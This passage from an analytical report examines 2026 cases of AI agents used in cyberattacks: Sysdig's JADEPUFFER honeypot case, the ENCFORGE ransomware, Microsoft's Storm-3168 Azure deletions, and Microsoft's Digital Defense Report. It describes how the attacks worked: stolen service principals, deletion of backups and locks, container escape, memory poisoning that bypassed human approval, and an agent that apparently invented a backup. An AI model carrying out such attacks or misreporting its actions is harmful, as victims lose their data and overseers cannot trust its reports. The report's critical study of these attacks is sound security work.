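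A decoy improves the evidence in one respect. Investigators usually arrive after an attack and work from the logs that survive, but Sysdig could record each program as it came in, to the second, and could test the attacker by planting text. Without the decoy, there would be no good way to distinguish the agent from a person.

But it also means that we can learn less about real companies from the first half of the attack. If the whole environment was a decoy, the credentials that the agent found were bait, and Sysdig had chosen to leave the factory-set password on the storage service. The agent's success there resembles a model's success on a test network with a planted route. It shows that an agent can recognise and use exposed credentials and factory-set passwords when they exist, but not how common they are at real companies.

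The decoy also weakens the claim about lateral movement. Clark concludes that the agent "moved laterally", but lateral movement stays within one organisation, and the production server belonged to a third party. The agent therefore moved laterally only around Sysdig's decoy, which it then used as a base to attack the third party. It didn't have to find a route through the third party's network, because the database was open to the internet and the agent already had the root password.

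The source of that password is unknown. Clark wrote only that Sysdig did not see the agent take it from the victim. A few days later, CyberScoop inferred in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, HSToday's reprint of part of a TechCrunch story, states as fact that someone obtained the credentials that way and handed them over. The inference is reasonable, but the operator could also have bought the password from an access broker or guessed it, or the agent might have stolen it somewhere Sysdig wasn't watching. On the available evidence, the agent broke into the decoy by itself but may have been given the password it used against the real victim.

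Sysdig has not named the victim, whose server was attacked in late June, according to CyberScoop. Sysdig's account of the damage comes from the programs it captured as they passed through the decoy, and the server's owner has not publicly confirmed it. People who run decoys usually restrict outgoing traffic so that criminals can't use them to attack others, and Clark's posts do not explain how this attack got out of the decoy.

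Other security companies have added very little. WatchGuard acknowledges in its threat database entry, *Ransomware*, that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. Brandefense's article, updated in October, also relies on Sysdig's account and wrongly claims that the agent discovered its target during the operation. Clark had told CyberScoop that a person chose the victim. The many articles about JADEPUFFER therefore depend on one source. Sysdig is a good source with unusually detailed records, but it also has a product to sell.

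### Why it failed as extortion

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once as output, and never saved or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the configuration items even by paying.

That argument may have a small gap. The agent evidently saw the output of its other programs, because it reacted to their errors. It could have received the key the same way, and the key could have been saved in a log on the operator's side. But the agent had not arranged to keep the key, and an operator who hadn't thought about decryption might not know to look for it.

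A surviving key would have helped with only part of the damage. According to the ransom note, customer data and personal information had also been encrypted, but the programs that Clark published encrypt only the Nacos configuration. The agent deleted the customer databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed them up to another server, whose address appears nowhere else in the attack. Sysdig found no evidence that anything was copied there. The agent may have invented the backup, or it may have planned one and then treated the plan as done, much as the agent in the 2025 espionage campaign reported passwords that didn't work.

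If the backup didn't exist, the operator had nothing to return and no stolen files to threaten the victim with. The note, as Clark reproduces it, names no price and doesn't threaten to publish anything. If a model made up the payment address, any money would have gone to a stranger.

The attack was still ransomware, since the note demanded payment. For the victim it was closer to sabotage, because without a backup the company would have lost its data even if it had paid.

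### The person who launched the agent

The early coverage went further than Sysdig had. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) described an attack that an agent had planned and executed "with no human directing it". *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reported that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objected the same day. He thought people were losing sight of the operator, who had directed the agent and could be held responsible. He also worried that readers would imagine software choosing targets for itself.

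Clark largely agreed. In the CyberScoop interview, also on 6 July, Clark said that a person had set up and aimed the operation, supplied the servers behind it and chosen the victim. By August Clark was saying more bluntly that "there's always a human behind it". HSToday's reprint maintains that none of this contradicts Sysdig's original claim, which concerned the technical execution. That is fair to the body of the post, but describing "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a model invited misreading, because choosing a victim and getting hold of a root password are also parts of an extortion operation, and often the hardest ones.

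Another of Sysdig's statements needed correcting. CyberScoop reported evidence that several models had taken part, because the agent had accessed keys for four AI providers. Clark then told TechCrunch that the keys were merely loot, according to *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story. Sysdig doesn't know which model drove the attack or what instructions it had. In the extortion and espionage cases of 2025, Anthropic could read the attackers' exchanges with Claude. Here only the victim's side was visible, so nobody can say how detailed the operator's instructions were, since "Get money out of this server" and a two-page plan would leave similar traces.

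Walton also said the operator looked like an amateur because they let the agent encrypt a system without storing the key and provided no Bitcoin address. The second claim is wrong as stated, since the ransom note does contain an address, but it may be right in substance if the operator never controlled the wallet. An experienced criminal trying out a new tool could have made the same mistakes, though, and anyone who handed the whole job to the agent could easily have overlooked the missing key.

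Clark argues that the skill needed for ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent", and Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam drew much the same lesson in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. If the operator was unskilled, the case supports them on destruction but not on extortion. Somebody who may have known very little about Nacos wrecked a production server in half an hour, but the agent made mistakes in the extortion that a competent affiliate would have caught.

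Agents may also be easy to notice. Clark said on the podcast that they are noisy, trying every approach and going down wrong paths, and that asking one to be stealthy makes it more likely to refuse. Sysdig was by then tracking more than 100 attackers that use agents. Most had done little beyond breaking in and stealing credentials, but JADEPUFFER carried its attack through to the end.

### The second visit and ENCFORGE

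On 3 July, two days after Sysdig's first post, the agent apparently came back to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported that this time it had purpose-built ransomware called ENCFORGE.

The June attack relied on throwaway scripts and the database's own encryption function. ENCFORGE is a finished program that searches a whole machine for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, training data and the indexes that AI applications search. It locks its encryption key with a public key, and only the matching private key can unlock it. An operator who keeps the private key can therefore restore the victim's files after payment, which corrects the worst commercial mistake of the first attack. ENCFORGE can't copy data out, however, so with ENCFORGE alone an operator can only threaten to leave the files encrypted.

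It isn't clear how much of this improvement was the agent's work. Clark suspects that the operator used AI to write ENCFORGE, mainly because most people now would, but says it is very hard to tell from a compiled program. The operator could also have bought it or written it by hand. In that case, the agent would only have had to deliver it, as an affiliate delivers a supplier's ransomware.

Langflow was running in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, so the agent had to get ENCFORGE out of the container. It tried to download ENCFORGE and failed. Over the next five and a half minutes, it wrote a series of scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before. The last was supposed to copy ENCFORGE onto the host machine, do a trial run, start the encryption and count the encrypted files.

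Clark sees the same behaviour here as in the 31-second repair, applied to a harder problem. The timing is weaker evidence of autonomy, though, because the gaps between versions ranged from 22 seconds to almost two and a half minutes, and a person with a coding assistant could have worked that fast.

There is also reason to doubt that ENCFORGE encrypted anything. The final script looked for the program where the failed download should have put it, and unless a later attempt succeeded, there was nothing there to copy. Sysdig's researchers fetched ENCFORGE from the attacker's server under a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested, which may be why the agent's download failed. Clark says the escape from the container worked but gives no count of encrypted files. On the podcast, Clark said the server held no AI models.

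The losses in Sysdig's second post are hypothetical. Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's AI model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. A company can back up a model like any other set of files, as Clark's own advice to keep offline copies implies, even though Clark writes that victims often can't restore encrypted models from backups as they can business files. The estimate is more useful as a guide to what an operator might think a model is worth.

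Sysdig attributes both visits to the same operator because the ransom notes contain the same contact email address and the attacks came from the same internet address. Morin said on the podcast that the notes also listed the same cryptocurrency wallet, but the ENCFORGE note that Clark published doesn't contain one. The email address had been public for two days, so an imitator could have copied it, but the victims' replies would then have gone to the original operator.

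The shared email also helps answer a question left over from June, when Clark's doubt about whether the model had invented the contact details in the first note was unresolved. An operator who puts an email address into a finished ransomware program probably reads messages sent there, so at least the address was likely real. In early July Sysdig had seen no other victims, but ENCFORGE had labels for tracking separate machines, and Microsoft later linked the operator to an attack in its Azure cloud.

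## The Storm-3168 attack on Azure, June 2026

On 25 September 2026, a week before the *Digital Defense Report* came out, Weizman and Mudi described an attacker who had used two stolen service principals to destroy data in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They linked the attack to JADEPUFFER and called it "agentic-driven". Sysdig had captured JADEPUFFER's programs but had to infer the damage from them. Because Microsoft runs Azure, it could see which deletions succeeded, but it had to infer who or what was sending the requests.

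### What a Storm number means

Microsoft gives a Storm number to activity that seems related when it doesn't yet know enough about who is behind it. Once it knows more, it switches to a two-word weather name whose second word shows a country or motive, such as Typhoon for China, Sleet for North Korea and Tempest for financially motivated criminals. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) uses both kinds of name, listing Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon among the attackers who have abused ARTEX, an AI framework for security testing. Some groups have both kinds of name. Malpedia's *Patched Lightning*, an entry in a catalogue of malware and attackers, lists Storm-0113 as an alias for that group.

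The name Storm-3168 therefore doesn't indicate whether the attacker was one person or several, whether they wanted money, or whether they were new. A group can keep its number for years. Storm-0501, a criminal group that has used ransomware since 2021, still had only a number when Microsoft described its cloud attacks in August 2025.

### How a stolen identity can delete a company's data

In the cloud, an attacker does not have to spread an encryption program from machine to machine. Customers create, change and delete everything they keep in Azure by sending requests to a management interface. Azure checks which identity sent a request and carries it out if that identity has permission.

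Companies give these permissions to programs as well as to people. Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example has a program that builds a copy of its ordering system every evening for testing and removes it in the morning. The program needs a service principal with the right to create and delete Azure resources, and a way to prove its identity, often a long password called a secret. Anyone who copies the secret can send requests as the program. If an administrator gave the program rights over everything the manufacturer keeps in Azure, the thief can delete the customer records as well as the test systems.

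None of this requires malware, so antivirus software has nothing to scan. Someone who steals a program's identity also doesn't have to get past a phone confirmation, because programs sign in without one. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a cloud break-in by Storm-2949, which had to deceive specific employees to get into their accounts. Stealing a program's identity can be easier. The attackers Microsoft described in November found applications' secrets exposed on GitHub, and the agent in Sysdig's decoy searched for cloud credentials as soon as it got in. It is unclear how Storm-3168 obtained its two service principals.

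### Eighteen hours in early June

The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that the attack lasted about 18 hours. Both service principals belonged to the same tenant, one organisation's area of Microsoft's cloud. The attacker used one to explore and the other mainly to destroy resources and collect credentials.

With the first service principal, the attacker sent more than 300 read requests over nearly 16 hours, listing the victim's virtual machines (rented computers that exist as software), its subscriptions and their contents. About 90 minutes in, the attacker used the second service principal to list the machines and resource groups in two subscriptions, which took five seconds. The second service principal then seems to have been idle for about 16 hours. When the attacker used it again, they first searched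 the settings of the victim's web applications, probably for passwords that developers had left there, and began the destruction soon afterwards.

| Point in the attack | Service principal | Activity | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 hours or so | First | Over 300 read requests | One every 3 minutes |
| About 1.5 hours in | Second | Listing machines and resource groups in two subscriptions | 5 seconds in total |
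| About 17.5 hours in | Second | Listing web application settings | Not stated |
| Last 35 minutes | Second | Over 150 destructive or credential-collecting operations | One every 14 seconds |
| About 7 of those minutes | Second | Over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts | One every 4 seconds |

Most attempts to delete storage accounts, which hold files and other data, succeeded. The attacker also targeted some hosted applications, several SQL databases, and a Key Vault, which holds passwords and encryption keys. Every attempt to delete a database failed because the requests specified a version of the management interface that Azure didn't support for databases.

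The damage is hard to estimate from these figures, because a storage account might be empty or hold ten years of customer records, and the more than 100 attempts could include several at the same account. But the attacker does seem to have wanted the loss to last. Weizman and Mudi list recovery protection locks among the targets, and removing those is much like a ransomware affiliate destroying the backups before encrypting anything.

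The deletion took seven minutes, less than 1% of the attack's duration. Anyone who had noticed the odd requests from the first service principal would have had most of a day to revoke its secret and look for others.

### The link to JADEPUFFER

Microsoft's summary of the case calls the activity "JADEPUFFER-linked" and "associated with Storm-3168", whereas The Hacker News reported that JADEPUFFER itself attacked Azure. A link could mean that the operator was the same, or that two operators used the same tool or rented the same servers.

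The attackers' behaviour is weak evidence that a single operator was behind both attacks. Storm-3168 and JADEPUFFER both collected credentials and deleted data, apparently without keeping a copy, but many criminals collect credentials, and people have been destroying exposed databases for years. Unlike Storm-3168, JADEPUFFER also encrypted part of what it attacked and left a ransom note. An internet address that appeared in both attacks would be much better evidence, particularly if the dates matched. Microsoft is in a good position to look for one because it can compare Azure sign-ins with the addresses Sysdig saw. Even a shared address wouldn't be conclusive, since criminals rent servers from one another.

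Microsoft also described the Azure attack as an evolution of JADEPUFFER's methods, according to The Hacker News. This is puzzling because the Azure attack happened in early June, before the late-June attack on the production database that made JADEPUFFER famous. The Azure attack is the later stage only in order of publication, unless the operator had already been active for some time before both attacks.

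In chronological order, the attacks look more like somebody learning extortion, though this reading rests on three incidents and assumes that one operator was behind all of them. In early June the attacker deleted data and, as far as anyone has reported, asked for nothing. In late June the agent demanded payment but didn't keep the decryption key, and in July ENCFORGE corrected that mistake.

### Would a script have looked any different?

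The link to JADEPUFFER may also be part of the reason for calling the Azure attack agentic. Sysdig classes JADEPUFFER as an "agentic threat actor", which it defines as "an operator whose attack capability is delivered by an AI agent". But an operator who has an agent can still run an ordinary script, so even proof that JADEPUFFER attacked Azure wouldn't show that it used an agent there. That evidence has to come from the actions in the attack, and most of those in the timeline fit a script at least as well as an agent.

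The attacker attempted one deletion every four seconds, which is too fast for a person clicking through Azure's web pages but also rather fast for an agent that stops to consider each deletion. The most likely explanation is a short program working through a list. An agent could have written that program during the attack, or a person could have written it a year earlier, and Azure would have received the same requests. The same is true of the listing of two subscriptions' contents in five seconds.

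Bulk deletion by a service principal isn't unusual. Elastic's *Azure Storage Account Deletions by User*, a guide to investigating an alert, warns that automation tools, cost-cutting projects and disaster recovery drills can all delete many storage accounts. Elastic suggests exempting the identities that such tools use outside production systems. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but an attacker who steals an exempted identity can then delete accounts without triggering the alert.

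The division of work between the two service principals may reflect their permissions rather than planning. If only the second had permission to delete things, the attacker had to use it for the deletions, whether the attacker was an agent or a person with two scripts.

The failed database deletions used an outdated interface version, an error that could have come from either a language model or an old script. A model might make this mistake because it learned from years of old documentation, but ordinary software can also rely on outdated interfaces. HashiCorp, whose tools let companies set up cloud systems automatically, has told customers to replace a component for Azure SQL servers that was based on a 2017 version of the interface.

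The attacker's behavior after the error is better evidence, and it suggests that the attacker was not an agent. Azure returns an error message for this kind of faulty request, and a capable agent that read the message should have been able to correct the version and try again, yet every deletion failed. In Sysdig's case, the agent got past both a failed login and a blocked deletion. The Azure attacker may have been a script that never checked the error messages, an agent that started a program and moved on without checking them, or an agent that was not very capable.

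The slow pace of the first 16 hours is also odd. At one request every 18 seconds, a cautious estimate of JADEPUFFER's pace, an agent could have sent 300 requests in an hour and a half. The attacker may have slowed down to avoid attention. But the 16-hour gap before the second service principal was used again would also make sense if a human operator had slept, gone to work and returned in the evening to approve the next step. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people made this kind of decision between reconnaissance and the later stages.

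Azure's management logs can show which identity sent a request, when, and whether the request succeeded. They don't contain the program that produced the request or the comments in that program, so there is no equivalent here to the best parts of Sysdig's evidence. Microsoft had stronger evidence in the November cases, where it could name ARTEX as the tool the attackers used.

Microsoft may well have traces of an agent that would settle whether AI orchestrated the attack, so its label deserves some weight. But a person with a couple of scripts would explain the timeline alone at least as well. The attack could have been AI-orchestrated, AI-assisted or neither.

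### Destruction without a known demand

Microsoft reported no ransom note and could not verify whether the attacker had copied any data, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026). The case is therefore evidence about destruction rather than extortion, and it wasn't ransomware unless the attacker made a demand that nobody has reported.

WinFuture's *Ransomware lässt KI-Agenten gezielt Azure-Umgebungen verwüsten* (2026) called the attack ransomware in its headline and blamed a ransomware group, while acknowledging that almost nothing was known about the background. It might turn out to be right about the group if the link to JADEPUFFER holds, but calling the attack ransomware would still not match what the attacker is known to have done in this case.

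Microsoft could have missed a ransom demand, because an email or phone call to the victim would not appear in Azure's management logs. But the victim would presumably have had a reason to tell Microsoft, and a criminal who wanted payment would normally make the demand hard to miss. The attack may have been sabotage, a trial run or an extortion attempt abandoned halfway.

The 300 read requests returned lists of machines and other resources, which show an attacker what exists and where, but they did not copy the files inside. It is harder to establish whether the attacker copied files separately, because Azure customers generally have to turn on detailed logging of access to stored files beforehand. If this victim hadn't done so, Microsoft may have had no record to check.

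If the attacker has no copy of the data, it has nothing to sell, and a victim who paid would be in the same position as JADEPUFFER's victim in late June.

It is unclear how much the victim recovered. The databases survived because the deletions failed. The Key Vault was probably recoverable even if the attacker deleted it, since Azure keeps deleted vaults for 90 days by default. Recovering the storage accounts would depend largely on whether the organisation had copies that the second service principal couldn't reach.

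### Storm-0501 and what the cloud already made easy

A year earlier, Microsoft had described a cloud attack that did end in extortion. The criminal group Storm-0501 broke into a large company with several subsidiaries, copied its data out of Azure, deleted the originals and many of the backups, and demanded a ransom. The group used no conventional ransomware in the cloud. Microsoft did not attribute any of the work to AI, though it can't rule out that someone in the group used a chatbot.

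Getting into the cloud took the most work. Storm-0501 already controlled part of the company's office network and had passwords for several privileged cloud accounts, but a second login check stopped it from using them. The group moved through the network to another subsidiary's systems and found a non-human account with the highest level of authority and no second check set up. Azure still blocked the sign-in until the attackers found a trusted company machine.

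After that, the cloud made the rest of the attack easier for them. One account gave them authority over all the company's subscriptions. From there they could find the valuable data and the backups, open the storage accounts to the internet and copy the contents to their own servers. Deleting a storage account takes one request, while encrypting the same data in an office network could mean running a program on hundreds of machines. Storm-3168 had the same advantage, which didn't depend on using an agent.

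Storm-0501 also dealt with obstacles better. When locks and other protections blocked some of the deletions, the attackers removed many of the protections and continued deleting. They tried to encrypt what they still couldn't delete and then deleted the key, but Azure retains deleted keys for 90 days, so the victim could recover the key. Finally, they used an employee's compromised account to demand payment from the victim on Microsoft Teams.

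The comparison weakens the case for using Storm-3168 as proof of what AI adds. Microsoft attributed no AI use to the other attackers, who adapted when a deletion failed and completed the extortion. Storm-3168, the supposedly agentic attacker, got the same kind of database request wrong every time, and no ransom demand has been reported.

Their speed is harder to compare. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0501 copied data "rapidly" but gave no times for the stages of the attack, so there is no human benchmark for Storm-3168's seven minutes. A benchmark for the deletions might not help much, because a simple script could delete 100 storage accounts just as quickly. An agent could save more time before the deletions, in finding a usable identity, understanding an unfamiliar company's systems and getting past obstacles. Storm-0501 had to do all of that, but the Storm-3168 timeline begins with both identities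 already stolen, and the exploration that followed took most of a day.

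## Which stages the October 2026 report says are automated

Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* links AI to almost every stage of an attack, from finding flaws to copying data out. The company's best statistics are about initial access, but they can't show whether the attackers used AI. Its best evidence of AI use comes from a few cases, most of which other organisations investigated.

Most of the claims are that AI speeds up work a person directs. Only JADEPUFFER and some similar intrusions involve an agent running the attack. Many of the AI statistics concern attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI. For instance, Microsoft found that four techniques made up about 90% of the attack activity against AI systems hosted in Azure, and that malicious links alone made up 52%, but people could have carried out all of those attacks by hand.

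### Finding flaws and turning them into attacks

Coker reports that attackers use AI models to look for flaws in source code, in finished programs and in the systems that run AI models. Microsoft went further in its November summary for heads of security, writing that finding a flaw and weaponising it "often needs only a well-written prompt". Whether a prompt is enough depends heavily on the model, as Kimi K3's failure in the Chrome test showed.

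Microsoft supports the claim with counts of CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. The *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), the web article that accompanied the full report, gives nearly 40,000 for the first half of 2026, and the November summary expects a record of about 72,000 for the year. AI may well explain much of the increase. But the catalogue lists flaws that somebody reported, usually so that the software's maker could fix them, and criminals have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret. The count therefore reflects the work of researchers and defenders more than the work of attackers.

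CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used is a better guide to what criminals do. CISA added more than 110 flaws between November 2025 and May 2026, about 16 a month, and added most of them within a week of disclosure. These additions amount to well under 1% of the flaws published over a similar period. The list supports Microsoft's claim that attackers move quickly, but it doesn't record whether they used AI.

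Microsoft's red team argues more specifically that "a patch is also a disclosure". When a company releases an update, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one, and the changes show roughly where the flaw was. This comparison used to take a patient specialist. If AI makes it faster and more reliable, a customer who waits a month to install the update runs a greater risk than before. The argument is plausible and comes from people whose job is to attack systems, but it is a judgement about what attackers can do and doesn't show how many criminals already work this way.

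According to the November summary, the attackers in the AI-orchestrated intrusions that Microsoft has seen consistently got in through internet-exposed services running software with known flaws, as JADEPUFFER did through Langflow. The victims could have fixed these flaws with an update. The Azure timeline doesn't explain how Storm-3168 stole its two service principals, but if Microsoft counts that attacker among these intrusions, it may have taken them from a server with known flaws. In Microsoft's evidence so far, AI that finds new flaws and agents that carry out attacks are separate developments.

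### Phishing and other ways in

According to Coker, Microsoft's figures for initial access show that phishing accounted for 23% of incidents in the 2026 reporting period, up from 7% in the previous one. Attacks on public-facing applications, meaning websites and other programs that anyone on the internet can reach, rose from 15% to 24%. Coker also writes that "social engineering overall" fell from 15% to 7%, but phishing is a kind of social engineering, so the overall figure can't be lower than the 23% for phishing. The 7% presumably covers only the other kinds, such as phone calls from a fake help desk.

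The figures come from Microsoft's telemetry, but the explanation that AI caused the increases seems to be Coker's own. Coker writes that the rise in phishing is "likely partly due" to generative AI and that the rise in application attacks is probably linked to AI tools for finding flaws, but attributes neither explanation to Microsoft. In its ten takeaways, Microsoft says that phishing and similar tricks "remain effective even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization". This describes how criminals phish but doesn't explain why phishing's share has tripled.

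Part of the increase in phishing may reflect a change in classification. Phishing and other social engineering together rose eight points, from 22% of incidents to 30%, which is half the rise in phishing alone. A scam that begins with an email and continues by phone could go in either category, so a change in how analysts sort such cases would move incidents between them. The trend also reverses what Microsoft had reported a year earlier, when DIGIT, a technology news site, wrote that ransomware operators were turning from phishing to phone calls and fake technical support. The reversal could be real, since criminals change their methods when something works better.

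The figures are also shares of all incidents. Routes outside these three categories fell from 63% of incidents to 46%, and Microsoft says the main routes in earlier years were malware on people's computers and exploit kits, which are packaged tools for attacking known flaws. A decline in those routes would have raised phishing's share even if criminals sent no more phishing emails than before.

Sophos' survey of victims, *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), shows the opposite trend in the use of software flaws. Exploited flaws had been the most common way in for three years, but in 2026 they fell from 32% of cases to 18%. Microsoft's figure for public-facing applications rose by nine points, probably over much the same period.

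Sophos and Microsoft counted different things. Sophos surveyed only organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year, across 17 countries. Microsoft's telemetry also covers espionage and other attacks that weren't aimed at getting a ransom. Government was the most attacked sector in Microsoft's data, with 27% of attacks, and spies are at least as interested in it as extortionists are.

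The categories don't match either. Sophos would presumably count a flaw in a laptop's web browser as an exploited flaw, but Microsoft's figures wouldn't include it under public-facing applications. Sophos's figures also depend on what victims could work out afterwards. If an employee remembers opening a strange invoice, the company has a ready explanation, but an attacker who came in through an old server may leave no trace that a small company would recognise.

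So attacks on software flaws could be growing among intrusions in general while shrinking as a share of ransomware. Sophos's sample is more relevant to ransomware, and its figures are some evidence against the idea that AI-discovered flaws drove ransomware over this period. They don't rule it out, because the number of such attacks could have grown while email attacks grew faster. The two companies agree more closely about email. Malicious email and phishing together account for half the cases in Sophos's survey.

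*Microsoft prévient et alerte* (Boero, 2026) says Microsoft's report found that nearly three quarters of intrusion attempts target people and their credentials. Phishing and other social engineering make up only 30% of incidents in Coker's figures, so the larger number must include other categories, such as stolen passwords, or come from different data. Sophos reports that 79% of ransomware attacks began with an "identity-based approach". That is exactly the sum of its figures for malicious email, phishing, compromised credentials and password guessing, so Sophos seems to count an email with an infected attachment as an identity attack even if nobody gave up a password. Sophos's own investigators found identity-related causes in 67% of 661 cases, which is probably the more reliable figure.

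None of this shows how much of the work a person did. Coker reports that, according to Microsoft, attackers can customise phishing for many targets at once. That saves the affiliate the writing and some of the research. Somebody still has to decide which companies to attack and what to do with the stolen passwords.

### Writing malware

Coker also reports that attackers frequently use AI to generate custom malware. This would help an affiliate, since antivirus software might not recognise a new version made for each victim. Coker gives no figure for how often this happens, and one would be hard to produce because analysts can rarely tell from a finished program whether a person or a model wrote it, as Clark found with ENCFORGE.

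Companies that run the models can see more, as Anthropic did when the British ransomware seller used Claude. Nothing in Coker's account suggests that Microsoft means more than this kind of help with programming, so the claim supports AI assistance but is little evidence of autonomy.

### Credentials, lateral movement and exfiltration

The boldest claim is about what attackers do after a compromise. According to Coker, Microsoft says AI has let them cut the time needed for credential discovery, lateral movement and exfiltration from days to minutes. This would be very important if it were true of all three stages, but the evidence for each is quite different.

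The evidence is strongest for credential discovery. JADEPUFFER's agent searched for passwords and keys as soon as it got in. Microsoft also describes malware called "s1ngularity", which hijacked AI command-line tools already installed on victims' computers and used them to search for secrets. These tools can often read a developer's files. The malware leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

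With this method, the attacker needs no AI account and doesn't have to know where each victim keeps passwords, because the victim's own AI tool can look for them. But somebody had to write and spread the malware in advance, and using the secrets afterwards was a separate job, so the attack was AI-assisted. Microsoft's summary doesn't separate the secrets the AI tools found from any that the malware's ordinary code collected.

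People's use of AI has also given thieves more to steal. Microsoft reports nearly 900,000 installations of malicious AI-assistant extensions that copied users' conversations with AI. Those conversations often contained credentials. Ordinary software can copy conversations, so the installations are evidence of a new target but don't show that AI has automated the theft.

Real attacks provide much less evidence of automated lateral movement. Models crossed a simulated network without help in the 32-step test. But JADEPUFFER moved only within Sysdig's decoy, and the Storm-3168 attacker already held two identities when Microsoft's timeline began. The best real example is probably the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people still approved the use of stolen credentials.

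An agent may not need to be very good at lateral movement, though. Microsoft says most of what gets exploited in identity weaknesses "has nothing to do with AI", and blames "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Standing access is permission that an account keeps even when nobody needs it. If the hypothetical manufacturer's test program can delete customer records at three in the morning on a Sunday, an attacker who steals its identity needs few further steps. A person could attack that company quickly too, so a fast attack isn't good evidence of a capable agent.

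An agent can't copy a large archive any faster than the network allows, so if AI has cut exfiltration from days to minutes, most of the saving must come from deciding what to take. An affiliate could instead steal everything and have a model sort it later, much as the August 2025 extortionist seems to have done. This would save many hours of reading but wouldn't shorten the copying.

### Encryption, ransom notes and negotiation

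None of Microsoft's ten takeaways mentions encryption, ransom demands or negotiation. Geller's line about AI "automating ransomware attacks" best fits JADEPUFFER, which Microsoft describes as the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack. Microsoft took the case from Sysdig, so the doubts about Sysdig's evidence, including the unknown source of the database password, also apply to Microsoft's account.

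Microsoft's summary doesn't mention whether any of the related intrusions it has seen ended in encryption or a ransom demand. Storm-3168, the linked attack that Microsoft has described in detail, involved no known demand. The summary's other ransomware example is Storm-1175, a group that breaks in through web-facing systems and installs Medusa ransomware. Microsoft uses the group to illustrate speed and doesn't mention it using AI.

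Criminals automated encryption long before they had AI agents, so it is an odd place to look for AI's effect. An agent could add some judgement about what to encrypt or destroy, but given JADEPUFFER's lost key, affiliates who want to be paid probably still need to check the decryption themselves.

There is even less evidence about the ransom itself. JADEPUFFER's agent left a ransom note, and in the August 2025 case Claude helped set the amounts, but no attack in Microsoft's chronology includes a documented negotiation by an agent. In Sophos's survey, 51% of the organisations that paid had negotiated the price down. A bad concession could cost the criminal hundreds of thousands of dollars, so criminals may automate negotiation later than the other stages, although a model could easily draft their messages.

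In the report's introduction, Microsoft says an economy of affiliates, access brokers and malware developers has made it easier to get into crime. Its forecast that AI is "likely to compound this trend" is reasonable.

### Microsoft's chronology and the dates of the cases

Microsoft describes AI attacks becoming more autonomous in three steps. From September to November 2025, AI helped orchestrate the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. From April to June 2026, models showed in laboratories that they could complete a full attack chain. In July 2026, increasingly complex autonomous attacks appeared in the real world.

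The chronology starts too late to include the case Anthropic published in August 2025 of an extortionist who used a coding agent, although that date is within the reporting period. Microsoft also describes the espionage campaign in milder terms than Anthropic, which credited the agent with most of the tactical work.

The laboratory dates are right, but Microsoft may have counted one test twice. Its summary says that Mythos and GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company, and that the AI Security Institute independently reached a similar finding. The institute's test also has 32 steps, and the same two models were the first to complete it, so both findings probably come from one test at one laboratory. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that two laboratories had confirmed each other's results.

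Microsoft also estimates that open-weight models lag by about seven months, but Kimi K3 had made that estimate outdated well before Microsoft published its report.

The July date for the real attacks is the month when Sysdig published its findings. JADEPUFFER's agent attacked the production database in late June, and Storm-3168 deleted storage accounts in Azure in early June, so both attacks happened during Microsoft's laboratory step. If an agent was behind the Azure attack, which is doubtful, the attack came about two months after the institute reported the first complete run of its test.

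Laboratory results thus appear to come before criminal use partly because of when each was published. That order also doesn't fit the espionage campaign, in which a group had given an agent most of the work on real networks at least five months before any model finished the 32-step test. Attackers didn't have to wait for a model that could do everything, because they could choose easier targets, make the difficult decisions themselves and check the agent's results. The test allowed none of these.

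There is also little evidence for "increasing complexity" in the attacks. ENCFORGE was a more elaborate program than the scripts of late June, but it may never have encrypted anything, and the operator used it on the same decoy about a week later. The record of real attacks is too short to establish a trend, and the institute's tests are much better evidence that agents' abilities are growing.

### Few attacks, human direction and no new methods

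Microsoft reports, however, that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low. In most of the real operations it has observed, complex end-to-end intrusions still "retain meaningful human direction". These statements describe what Microsoft sees across its customers, while the claims about autonomy describe particular cases or what models can do in tests. Microsoft's broader observations are therefore the better guide to the typical ransomware attack in 2026, which a person was probably running.

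Coker's account seems to conflict with this, because it describes sophisticated attackers' campaigns as needing "limited intervention from operators". Both could be true, since people stepped in rarely in the espionage campaign but made the most important decisions.

People can also spend those minutes badly. In tests of the agents that companies use, Microsoft's red team found that people ignored requests for approval, and that an attacker could bypass the requests by planting a false policy in the agent's memory. An affiliate who approves an attacking agent's proposals is unlikely to be more careful than an office worker. So "meaningful" human direction is hard to measure, and Microsoft's summary doesn't define it. The summary also doesn't put a number on "low", so it will be difficult to tell next year how much has changed.

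The qualification about human direction applies to complex intrusions, and simple ones may be more automated. JADEPUFFER's attack on an exposed database was similar to those criminals had long carried out with scripts, so agents might take over the crudest kind of extortion while people continue to run attacks on companies like the manufacturer.

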